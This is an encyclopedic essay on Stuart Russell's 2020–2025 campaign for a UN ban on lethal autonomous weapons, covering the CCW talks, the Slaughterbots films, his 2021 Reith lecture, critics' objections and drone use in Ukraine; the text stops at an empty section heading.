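# Stuart Russell's campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, 2020 to 2025

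## Autonomous weapons, the UN talks and Russell's part in them before 2020

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading textbook on artificial intelligence. Since 2013 he has argued for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can locate, select and attack human targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Russell has briefed their delegates, organised other scientists to support a treaty and initiated a short film on the subject that millions have watched. The press usually calls these weapons "killer robots", a name he considers misleading.

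### What makes a weapon autonomous

Governments began their talks without a shared definition of autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted this in the report of an early expert meeting, and for its own purposes defined them as weapons that can independently select and attack targets. Some delegations treated autonomy as something mysterious that might require learning or even self-awareness.

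Russell thinks there is no mystery about what makes a weapon autonomous, and he usually compares such a weapon with a chess program. A programmer writes the program and someone starts it. The game soon reaches positions that no one has ever seen, and the program works out from the board which enemy piece to take. The programmer did not choose that capture and could not have listed it beforehand. In *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Russell (2019) gave a committee of the Dutch parliament a more exact test. A weapon is autonomous if no human has identified and approved the specific targets, either in advance or on detection, and an algorithm picks them from sensor data that arrives after launch.

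This excludes much military technology. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, because a person decides what to hit. Russell also excludes antimissile systems, which choose their own targets, because those targets are missiles and not people. He does not object to military AI in general, and thinks that better detection of surprise attacks, for instance, could be beneficial.

The chess comparison does not settle how much human involvement is enough. Many delegates preferred to talk about "meaningful human control", and Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, a record of that year's talks by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted 18 states that showed interest in the idea. France found it too vague. The US delegation wanted to speak of human judgment, exercised at every stage from development to use. According to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots*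 (2020), a survey of national positions, the Dutch government held that control during programming, before deployment, was sufficient. A weapon could meet the Dutch standard and still be autonomous by Russell's definition. Russell told delegates that defining autonomy was "straight-forward". He was probably right, but much of the disagreement was about control.

### The Convention and its consensus rule

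The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The treaty has a general framework and separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and any member may propose a new protocol. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 126 member states and five protocols in July 2023. Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief when the subject of autonomous weapons first came up, recalled in Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* that, given this precedent, the CCW seemed to everyone "a perfect fit".

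Its members held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016, at their Review Conference, the main meeting they hold every five years, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group consists of national delegations, and every member state may take part. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* explains that non-member states, international organisations and campaigners may also take part. The group discusses the subject and reports, but it cannot open treaty negotiations unless the member states adopt a negotiating mandate at a Review Conference or an annual meeting.

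The CCW works by consensus at each of these steps, so a decision passes only if no member objects. A single government that opposes a treaty can therefore block the group's report, refuse the mandate, or reject the text at the end of negotiations.

Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traced the consensus rule to the founding conference, whose delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Later meetings followed the precedent, although the UN's legal office advised in 1995 that members could choose another procedure. When opponents blocked bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, supporters concluded treaties elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008.

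There is still a case for consensus. Rosert, who wants a two-thirds majority instead, grants that states are more likely to comply with rules they have all accepted. The Russian Federation (2024) has praised the CCW's consensus decisions for balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate national security interests". A majority vote would not make the leading military powers join a treaty, which is a difficulty for the campaign because a treaty binds only the states that join it.

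### Three duties in the law of war

Much of the argument in Geneva has been about whether autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The duty of distinction forbids attackers to target civilians or use inherently indiscriminate weapons. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires.

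In his assessment for the Dutch parliament, Russell judged that software could probably tell combatants from civilians in most situations, though not perfectly. He thought judgments of proportionality and necessity were probably beyond the AI of the time. A human operator would have to make them in advance, with reasonable certainty, for every attack the weapon might carry out on its mission, which would limit the missions that could lawfully be launched. Russell thought the operator would be accountable for an unlawful killing, despite the common worry that nobody would be. An operator who could have predicted the attack would be culpable, and if the attack was unpredictable, launching the weapon would have been negligent.

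American and British delegates have generally argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the danger to civilians, because automated target identification is faster and more precise. Israel's delegation made a similar point in 2015, adding that humans would remain responsible for using the weapons lawfully. At the same meeting, Greece's delegate asked, "for the sake of argument", what the legal basis for a prohibition would be if the weapons could comply fully with humanitarian law. The question matters because the case for a ban based on poor target recognition weakens as recognition improves. Russell came to believe that both sides had given accuracy far too much attention. He argues instead that a few people could launch enough of these weapons to kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

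### From an email to Slaughterbots

Russell's 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how he became involved. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support for a new campaign against killer robots. He had spent more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty and belonged to the organisation's Northern California committee, but the email still puzzled him. It raised the possibility that a robot might shoot children who were playing with toy guns. He replied that his profession might begin by adopting a rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people. He later judged the campaign's focus on accidental killing a strategic mistake.

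In April 2015 Russell addressed the second informal meeting in Geneva, which delegates from 90 countries attended. He was asked, among other things, to assess whether an autonomous weapon could be built. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates were then saying that this could happen within 20 to 30 years; Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". He went through the components. Small quadcopters could already fly in formation through narrow windows. Software in self-driving cars could track people in video, and programs that played multiplayer games could make tactical decisions. Remotely piloted aircraft already carried suitable weapons. Combining these would in some ways be easier than building a self-driving car, which must not make mistakes. A weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, because it can send three.

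A campaigner who took part in the meeting wrote in The New Atlantis (2015) that Russell's talk scared the diplomats. Russell told them that a Terminator-style humanoid robot would be "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" compared with what engineers could soon build, and urged them to ask where an arms race would end. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped shape US policy on these weapons, spoke in the same session. He shared some of the concern about machines interacting unpredictably, but proposed that states negotiate "rules of the road" for them.

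Russell had hoped to win governments over by appealing to their self-interest. He says the talk made him "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and the British, who, he suspects, wanted to keep their military superiority. He may be conflating two meetings, because Human Rights Watch records Venezuela's participation only from 2016. Pakistan had called for a ban in 2013 and Cuba in 2014, so the talk was most popular with governments that already supported one.

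He then turned to his own profession. GBH (2015) reported that an open letter calling for a ban was his idea. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, organised the letter and released it that July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. In the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the signatories warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would sooner or later reach the black market. The letter asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which left room for defensive systems. It was signed by 4,667 AI researchers, including almost all the leading figures in the field, and nearly 27,000 other people. The following April, 41 prominent American researchers sent a similar letter to President Obama.

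The letter showed where much of the AI profession stood but did not clear up what the weapons were. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder, 2017), Russell described a meeting with a very senior US defence official. The official assured him, in all seriousness, that his experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer system in the Terminator films. Russell concluded that a film might explain what papers and slides had failed to. He wrote a one-page outline, and a production company called Space Digital turned it into a script, though he said it kept little of his outline. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

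The result, *Slaughterbots*, runs for just under eight minutes. In it, a chief executive shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into a mannequin's skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and against students. The drones are computer-generated, but many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real.

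The film came out in November 2017, just before the expert group's first session, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots screened it at a side event in Geneva, as ICT4Peace reported. Russell also spoke in the formal session. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Campaigners had been giving a similar estimate a few years before. In the interview with Crowder, Russell estimated that a wartime crash programme could produce the weapon in the film in less than two years, without any research breakthrough.

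Russia's delegation had another objection, somewhat at odds with the first. According to Defense One (2017), the delegation called it "hardly acceptable" for the talks to restrict the benefits of autonomous technology. Russell replied that the ban on biological weapons had not stopped research in biology.

The session ended with an agreement to keep talking. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 22 states in favour of a ban by then, while Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States strongly opposed discussing even a politically binding measure. France and Germany proposed a non-binding declaration as a compromise. Russell called the agreement "a small victory" because any one government could have ended the process. He put the chance of a ban within the next decade at less than 50 percent.

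### Where governments stood in 2020

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument, such as a treaty or protocol. A year later Russia and the United States were still calling a treaty "premature". The group did agree on eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. The principles added no prohibitions to existing law.

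Human Rights Watch found that by August 2020, 97 countries had stated a view on autonomous weapons and 30 of them had called for a ban. The count understates the support for new law, because the Non-Aligned Movement, with about 125 member states, had repeatedly asked for a binding instrument as a bloc. Of the six countries that Human Rights Watch named as heavy investors in autonomous weapons (China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States), only China was among the 30, and it wanted to ban only their use, not their development or production.

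The opponents' reasons varied. The US government considered existing humanitarian law adequate and warned against stigmatising weapons that "can have military and humanitarian benefits". Russia also held that existing law covered the matter, and dismissed "human control" as subjective. Britain insisted on human authority over every decision to strike but saw no need for a treaty to secure it. Australia argued that autonomy could help avoid civilian casualties, and the Netherlands argued that a ban was unworkable because most AI comes from civilian research.

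The pandemic delayed the talks planned for 2020. When delegates met that September, many countries proposed negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), but the consensus rule still applied. The next Review Conference was due in December 2021.

By this time Russell had given dozens of presentations, taken part in hundreds of interviews and media events, and led a delegation of scientists to the White House. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology he concluded that the merits of an argument play "at best a secondary role" in arms control and can even hurt one's cause. Petitions and the film had reached many people but had not persuaded the governments that could block a ban, and he saw little use in repeating his position more energetically to opponents who held "all the cards". In late 2019 he joined a small private meeting in Boston, where supporters and opponents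 of the weapons looked for a compromise.

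## Russell's argument for a ban and how the ban would work

Russell's first argument for a ban is that one person can launch as many autonomous weapons as they can afford, because the weapons need no operators. A large military drone needs a ground crew, of up to 15 people by one estimate he has heard, so an attacker who wants to fly more drones has to train more people. Russell calls autonomous weapons scalable, a term computer scientists use for services such as Google's search engine, which can answer twice as many queries if the company buys twice as many computers. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he called the military version of scalability "scalable death" and said it amounts to a weapon of mass destruction.

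### A million weapons for £6 million

A weapon with no crew can also be very small. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell imagined a lethal quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish and estimated that an ordinary shipping container would hold a million. He expects mass production to make them cheap, and told a parliamentary committee that one might cost as little as a landmine, about £6 (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A million would then cost £6 million. In a 2023 interview, Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, he said that terrorist groups could afford to buy them in such numbers.

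The £6 figure is a guess about future prices. The autonomous munitions that armies could buy in 2024 cost about $50,000 each, according to Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?*, so a million would cost $50 billion. They are much larger than the weapons Russell has in mind, since they fly up to 50 kilometres and can destroy a vehicle. Even so, the price would have to fall several thousandfold to reach £6.

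The weapons would not have to be very reliable if their failures were independent, because an army could send several. If it sent three that each work 80% of the time, as in Russell's example, all three would fail in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and at least one would succeed in 99.2%. But weapons from one factory would run the same software, so their failures may well not be independent. Russell himself told the committee that researchers had made an algorithm mistake a plastic turtle for a rifle by putting faint markings on it. A pattern that fools one weapon would probably fool the other two.

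Russell thinks lethal autonomous weapons would in some ways be worse than nuclear ones. An attacker could program them to kill only the men of a city, or only one ethnic group, and they would leave buildings standing and no radioactive crater behind. A swarm could hold a city the size of New York by killing a small fraction of its people and threatening the rest. A war could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold like the first use of a nuclear bomb. The weapons would spread as small arms do, and Russell estimates that around 100 million AK-47 rifles are outside government hands.

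Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare who joined Russell on the podcast, agrees that drone swarms can be weapons of mass destruction. He thinks a million drones could do as much harm as the Hiroshima or Nagasaki bomb, but not nearly as much as the largest hydrogen bombs. He also expects swarms that include tanks or artillery to remain limited to the stronger military powers, because such equipment is hard to obtain. Russell replied that this was why he had specified small devices.

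### Accuracy and the sole ownership fallacy

The United States and Britain argue that better target recognition would spare civilians. Russell objects that they assume armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use piloted drones. If more parties use these weapons, more often and in more confused settings, civilian deaths could rise even though each attack is more accurate. For example, halving the error rate would not reduce civilian deaths if the number of attacks rose tenfold. Accuracy also would not protect civilians from someone who means to kill them, because the same recognition software would help the attacker find them.

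Kallenborn also worries that drones could deliver chemical and biological agents precisely. Armies gave up these weapons partly because the wind could carry the agents back onto their own troops, and precise delivery would remove that reason for restraint.

Russell uses the phrase "sole ownership fallacy" for the assumption that only one's own forces, and perhaps one's allies, will have the new weapons. That assumption was more or less true of the American Predator drone for some years. He sees the fallacy in the common claim that autonomous weapons keep soldiers out of harm's way, which is true only until the other side has them too. On the podcast he recalled hearing in the White House that the United States would never develop or use such weapons for mass killing. He thought this was naive even if sincere, because weapons made by the million spread beyond the army that ordered them.

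Russell's model for how a great power might change its mind is Richard Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists had written to President Johnson that such weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. Henry Kissinger later put a similar argument to Nixon. The argument was about American security, since a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help weaker enemies more than it helped the United States. Britain helped to start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell hopes that Washington and London will see that they have accepted this reasoning before.

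Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is a good but imperfect precedent for an appeal to self-interest. As Russell acknowledges, biological weapons were awkward to use in battle, so Nixon gave up less than a president would by renouncing autonomous drones.

### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who had spoken alongside Russell in Geneva in 2015, criticised the mass-killing scenario soon after the film *Slaughterbots* came out. In an IEEE Spectrum article, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes at length, he accepted that the technology existed but disputed four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them works, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. He called these "questionable, at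 best, to completely fanciful", and said chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

Russell and three colleagues wrote a point-by-point reply. Scharre responded in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018) that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react.

In his later answer to the points about terrorists, Russell distinguishes between weapons made in a garage and weapons made in a factory. He concedes that no treaty could stop people from converting dozens of civilian drones into weapons, and expects this to make a typical terrorist attack perhaps ten times as deadly. But an attack on a whole city would need hundreds of thousands of weapons, which would have to come from a factory. If production is legal, he argues, terrorists will buy the weapons where they now buy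 Kalashnikovs. Chemical and biological weapons have been harder for such groups to get because no company sells them. Kallenborn gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had about a billion dollars, yet one of its members fell into a vat of what the cult thought was botulinum toxin and came out unharmed.

Russell and Scharre therefore disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Scharre also thinks it is too late to keep crude autonomous weapons from terrorists. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), his last contribution to the exchange, he cited an attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and predicted larger attacks with more autonomy. He did not expect non-state groups to cause mass destruction. The two still disagree about whether governments will order small anti-personnel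 weapons in vast numbers and then lose control of them.

Scharre was surely right that armies would find countermeasures, but stopping most of a swarm may not be enough. Kallenborn cited a model by students at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked a destroyer and about four got through. Bodyguards who shoot down 19 of 20 drones have still failed if the last one kills the person they are protecting. It is also hard to see how chicken wire, which may protect a window, would protect a crowd.

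Kallenborn himself worries about mistakes. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean ten errors in a swarm of 10,000 drones. The drones also share information, so one that mistakes a civilian for a soldier can pass the error to all the others. The swarm can also behave badly in ways nobody foresaw, even when each drone reads its surroundings correctly, because its movements emerge from many drones following simple rules. Testing one drone would therefore reveal little about how ten thousand behave together. This is a reason to keep accuracy in the debate, even if Russell is right that it has had too much attention.

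Scharre worries more about speed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared autonomous weapons to the trading programs that have caused sudden stock-market crashes, and asked whether two sides' machines could escalate a conflict into a "flash war" before people could intervene. Russell shares this fear and points to the Cold War false alarms in which a person stopped a nuclear launch.

### What has happened in Ukraine

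Russell had estimated that a crash programme could produce autonomous weapons in under two years. In 2023 he told the House of Lords committee that most people in AI were surprised by how slowly the weapons had arrived. He attributed this partly to military caution about breaking humanitarian law and partly to the refusal of the most talented researchers to work on them. The delay does not refute his estimate, which assumed a large effort that, as far as he knew, no government had made. But it shows that governments may leave a feasible weapon unbuilt for years even without a treaty.

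In *AI weapons*, a February 2023 article in Nature, Russell argued that the war in Ukraine was bringing autonomous weapons closer and that it showed why the world must ban them. By April 2024 he thought it "pretty well accepted" that Ukraine had moved to fully autonomous weapons, because jamming was cutting the link between drones and their pilots. Scientific American also quoted a Ukrainian commander, Yaroslav Honchar, as saying that his country already carried out robotic operations without human intervention.

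Other accounts are more cautious. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study, found that AI helped drones to navigate, recognise targets and track them, but that the systems typically did not find, select and attack targets on their own. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the journalist Craig Smith reported that a person still chose the target for the systems he examined in March 2026, after which the drone could complete the strike despite jamming. By Russell's definition such a drone is not autonomous, because a human has approved the specific target.

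The clearest case to the contrary became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown to the front in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode", with no human supervision. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) described the test as a one-off. If the account is true, the drones fit Russell's definition exactly, but it comes from a drone maker, and two months later Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed.

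Ten drones are far fewer than a million, and no public account up to late 2026 describes an autonomous attack on the scale Russell warns of, by a government or anyone else. But cheap drones in general have spread much as he expected. UN News (2025) reported that Ukraine had turned low-cost drones into effective weapons, and that a UN-appointed investigation had found Russian drone attacks on civilians to be crimes against humanity. Attackers evidently do not need full autonomy to do great harm with cheap drones.

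The war also counts against Russell's claim to the Lords that small groups of weapons would gain no particular advantage from autonomy, because human pilots would do better for the foreseeable future. Jamming gives an army a reason to want autonomy in even a single drone, and so does a shortage of soldiers. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, Ukraine aims to replace its fighters in direct combat with autonomous, crewless systems. Both reasons make a ban harder to negotiate.

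### What the ban would cover

Russell would ban the physical weapons but not the software. The code that could direct such a weapon is already in the public domain, and he thinks trying to contain it is "probably futile". He is most concerned with anti-personnel weapons. He says autonomous submarines raise different problems, such as accidental clashes, because few civilians are underwater and nobody will buy millions of submarines.

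A ban would be hard to verify because a piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical. Kallenborn told Scientific American that a government could delete a few lines of code before inspectors arrived and put them back afterwards. Russell agrees that inspecting software is hopeless, and would regulate the design of piloted weapons instead. His main requirement is an air gap, meaning no physical connection between the onboard computer and the firing circuit. The computer could steer and process images, but only a signal from a remote human operator could trigger an attack, so a software update could not make the weapon autonomous.

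A government could still replace the human pilot at the other end of the link with an AI system. Russell grants this, though he notes that such a weapon would be slower and easier to jam. So he would also require the number of piloted weapons to correspond to the number of piloting stations. This rule would easily catch an army with a hundred million drones and five stations, which plainly does not intend to have people fly them. Ordinary cases would be harder. Many attack drones destroy themselves when they strike, so one pilot can use up a great many, and a large stockpile would be weak evidence that an army plans to fly them without people.

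Russell's model for controlling civilian parts is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires companies that make chemicals on a control list to account for what they produce and check who is buying it and why. He would put similar duties on the few large makers of small quadcopters, most of them in China. A manufacturer would have to refuse an order for five million from a post office box in Libya. Buyers can evade such controls, as Syria's government did when it used shell companies to obtain materials for its chemical weapons. But Russell is trying to prevent mass production, which is much harder to hide than production in a workshop.

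Kallenborn is more hopeful about checks after an attack. Investigators can examine the code in downed or captured drones. If thousands of drones attack together, investigators can also infer that people were not controlling each one. He admits that these checks work by exposing and punishing the offender, and would matter little in a war between major powers.

Russell accepts that a treaty without verification might not serve American interests. The Biological Weapons Convention had no verification, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. Russell told Zeta Alpha that distrust between the United States and China was the main problem, and proposed that scientists start working on inspection methods before any government commits to a ban. Scientists worked on such methods for two decades before the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996.

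Critics doubt that rivals would comply. Keith Scott, in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, called Russell's position "arguably naïve" because adversaries would not be so scrupulous. Scott weakened the point by describing the position as a halt to all research in the field, which Russell has never asked for. The air gap would also have a military drawback even for states that complied. A drone that can fire only on its pilot's signal cannot attack once the enemy jams that signal, so the ban would remove the ability to attack despite jamming, which is what makes autonomy attractive in Ukraine.

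### A size limit, or non-proliferation first

The private meeting in Boston in late 2019 took place at the home of Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The participants seemed to be making no progress until they discussed a narrower ban. It would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, ruling out the small ones that could form swarms. It would let the major powers keep developing autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft.

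Their precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Russia called the conference because its diplomats feared an arms race after one of its engineers designed a bullet that burst inside its victim. The delegates banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams, a limit that still holds, at least approximately. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell mentioned payloads of 5 or 20 kilograms as possible thresholds and said this approach might achieve more in the long run than insisting on a total ban.

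A year later, in Issues in Science and Technology, he called such an agreement "better than nothing" but "far from ideal". Governments that signed it would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller and cheaper models, and a black market would probably appear. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. For example, soldiers may not use even the irritant gases that police in many countries use on their citizens. This is a reasonable case for preferring a total ban, but the size limit fits his main argument more closely, because the danger he describes comes from small weapons in huge numbers.

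Robert Trager, a political scientist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a different order of steps in a reply to Russell's essay, also in Issues in Science and Technology. He would first try to stop the most advanced autonomous weapons from spreading, then build norms against their use on that foundation. Governments followed this order with nuclear weapons, setting up the non-proliferation system decades before the treaty that prohibits them. Trager argued that major powers generally do not give up a militarily important technology unless they have a substitute. They could renounce biological weapons because they had nuclear weapons, which they considered more effective for the same purpose. This is also why the Soviet violation did the other signatories little harm. Autonomous weapons will probably do things that no other weapon can, so Trager expects the major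 powers to keep them, and smaller states to do the same if they fear that their rivals will.

Trager explains better than Russell does why Nixon's decision was possible and why an American president might not repeat it. But his alternative also has difficulties. Major powers would have to offer security guarantees to countries that gave up a means of defence, and he concedes that it might not work. It would also leave the weapons with the governments from whose stocks Russell expects them to leak. And companies in Israel, Turkey and China were already offering weapons that Russell considered autonomous when he reviewed the market on the podcast in 2021.

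## The 2021 film, the Reith lecture and evidence to the House of Lords

In the months before the Review Conference of December 2021, Russell took his case to the public. In June he and three co-authors published "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned" in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In August he wrote "It's time to ban autonomous killer robots before they become a threat" for the Financial Times. CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley, listed both in *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Russell thinks companies already sell such weapons, and that the danger of mass killing will come when factories make them by the million. His position is therefore consistent with both titles, though they seem to conflict on whether the threat has arrived. The Financial Times title uses "killer robots", a name he considers misleading, but newspapers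 usually write their own headlines.

### "if human: kill()"

On 30 November the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, a sequel to *Slaughterbots*. The Manchester company behind the first film also made the sequel, according to Prolific North's *Space Film & VFX releases sequel to viral film Slaughterbots*. The film consists largely of invented news clips. In them, according to Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons*, drones and armed robots use face recognition to kill protesters and police officers, help with bank robberies and assassinate scientists. Max Tegmark, the Institute's co-founder, told Axios that the weapons in the film would be used mainly "by civilians on civilians".

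These scenes fit Russell's argument less well than the first film did, because his argument is about mass attacks. A bank robber needs only a few weapons and could make them from civilian drones despite a treaty, though a ban would still keep robbers from buying ready-made ones.

In its press release for the film, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the Future of Life Institute endorsed a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross for a new, legally binding prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. This is close to the ban Russell wants. Campaigners had just under two weeks to use the film before the Review Conference opened on 13 December.

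Russell had initiated the 2017 film, but the Institute produced the sequel, and his documented role was to discuss it afterwards. He joined a panel with Tegmark, Richard Moyes of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Maya Brehm of the Red Cross, and gave an interview about the ideas behind the film. The Future of Life Institute's *If Human* dates the panel and interview to 1 and 2 December. According to Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, he argued in the interview that even "good actors" would ultimately harm themselves by using such weapons.

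Three weeks after the release, Jones (2021) wrote in *FLI December 2021 Newsletter* that the film had an audience of over 10 million people across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. The Institute claims more than 70 million views for the original, which had been out for four years. Forbes, Popular Mechanics and the BBC covered the sequel, and Russell appeared in a segment on both films on the BBC's Click. Jones thought the sequel was well placed to influence the delegates in Geneva. The figures come from the Institute itself and cannot show whether any delegate watched the sequel.

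### The Reith lecture

The BBC has broadcast the Reith Lectures since 1948 and invites one prominent figure each year to give them. Russell gave the 2021 series, *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. He recorded the second of his four lectures, "The Future Role of AI in Warfare", in Manchester on 3 November. The BBC broadcast it on 8 December, the day the Group of Governmental Experts finished its last session before the Review Conference.

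His main point was that autonomous weapons already exist. "You can buy them today. They are advertised on the web," he said, as Common Dreams quotes him. His example was the Kargu, a Turkish quadcopter the size of a dinner plate. According to the International Bar Association's *Autonomous weapons*, he also said that groups of graduate students could build people-hunting drones cheaply and quickly.

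He again compared the weapons with nuclear ones. UNA-UK's *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern* quotes him as saying that small autonomous weapons might cost $5 to $10 each, and that allowing their mass production would be "like selling nuclear weapons in Tesco". He said a buyer could have 20 million of them for the price of one F-35 fighter. That is roughly right only at $5 each, which comes to $100 million. These prices are guesses, as is the £6 estimate he later gave the House of Lords.

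In the lecture, Russell said he was not questioning the general morality of defence research. According to the short summary in the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, he also acknowledged that armies would use AI in fighter aircraft, tanks and submarines, but said he was mainly concerned with weapons that choose human targets.

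Published accounts differ on how the weapons relate to the subject of the other lectures, general-purpose AI, which could learn any task a human can. In the International Bar Association's article, Russell argues that such AI is only a short step away and worries that a software upgrade could one day connect it to a fully networked army. In Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), a review of the whole series, he admits that it is a long way off. His case for a ban does not depend on which account is right, because the weapons he describes do not need general-purpose AI.

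In the Bar Association's article, Alex Leveringhaus, an expert on military intervention at the University of Surrey, doubted that AI-powered weapons pose a special risk compared with other weapons. He worried instead that machines could carry wars over resources into space, the polar regions and the deep ocean, where people cannot live. Few civilians would be in danger there, so this is nearly the opposite of Russell's concern.

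Russell defended the alarming tone. "I think a little bit of fear is necessary," he said, because it makes people act in time, which they had failed to do about climate change. The World Socialist Movement's summary describes him as optimistic about a comprehensive ban, given existing treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons, landmines and blinding lasers. He sounded less hopeful a few months later, when he wrote that policy advocacy, public outreach and small-group talks among experts had "all yielded little progress so far" (Russell, 2022).

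### Scott's critique

Keith Scott, who teaches at De Montfort University, objected less to Russell's opinions than to how the BBC presented them. He argued that it had treated an active campaigner as a neutral expert. To show how little time other speakers had, he timed the recording and found that Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, or 73.72% of the programme.

Three people who work in defence put questions or comments to Russell: Air Commodore David Rowland of the Ministry of Defence, Steven Meers, who headed the AI laboratory at the ministry's research agency, and Keith Dear of Fujitsu's defence business. Together they had 4 minutes and 43 seconds, or about 8%.

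Scott concedes that the BBC called the programme a lecture and not a debate, and it is not unusual for a lecturer to speak for three quarters of the time. His figures also show that the three defence speakers took about two thirds of the time given to the ten questioners, so the producers did not neglect the military view in the discussion. In response to the lectures, BBC Radio 4 also broadcast a companion series, *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, in which the presenters discussed AI in warfare with Ulrike Franke, a specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations. This partly answers Scott's call for more voices, though many people who heard the lecture will have missed it.

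Scott has a better case about the content. The lecture's title described it as an account of AI in warfare, but he thought it was an argument against one kind of weapon. Armies may well use AI more for supply and planning. By the figures he cites, combat troops made up 28% of the US Army in 1918 but only 11% in 2005, and most of the others worked in support. AI could predict when vehicles will need repair, manage stocks and drive supply trucks. It could also help commanders by sorting sensor data, listing options and estimating the likely result of each. Scott says that Russell never mentioned these uses, which left listeners thinking that autonomous weapons were the only issue. A lecture with this title should have covered them, but they do not weaken the case for a ban, because an army can automate its supply trucks without letting machines choose whom to kill.

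Scott also claims that Russell wants to stop all research in the field, which would prevent scientists from working on defences. Russell's statements contradict this. He wrote in 2022 that scientists have "some obligation to help those who are willing to die to protect ...", and his proposed ban would not cover software.

The claim has some basis, however. In 2013 Russell suggested a professional rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill, and anyone who followed it would have to give up some research that his treaty would allow. In 2022 he was still trying to get the profession to take a stand, and was setting up a task force on autonomous weapons at the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. So he does want researchers to refuse some work that he would not have the law forbid. Even the professional rule would let them study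 jamming, decoys and other defences.

### The British definition

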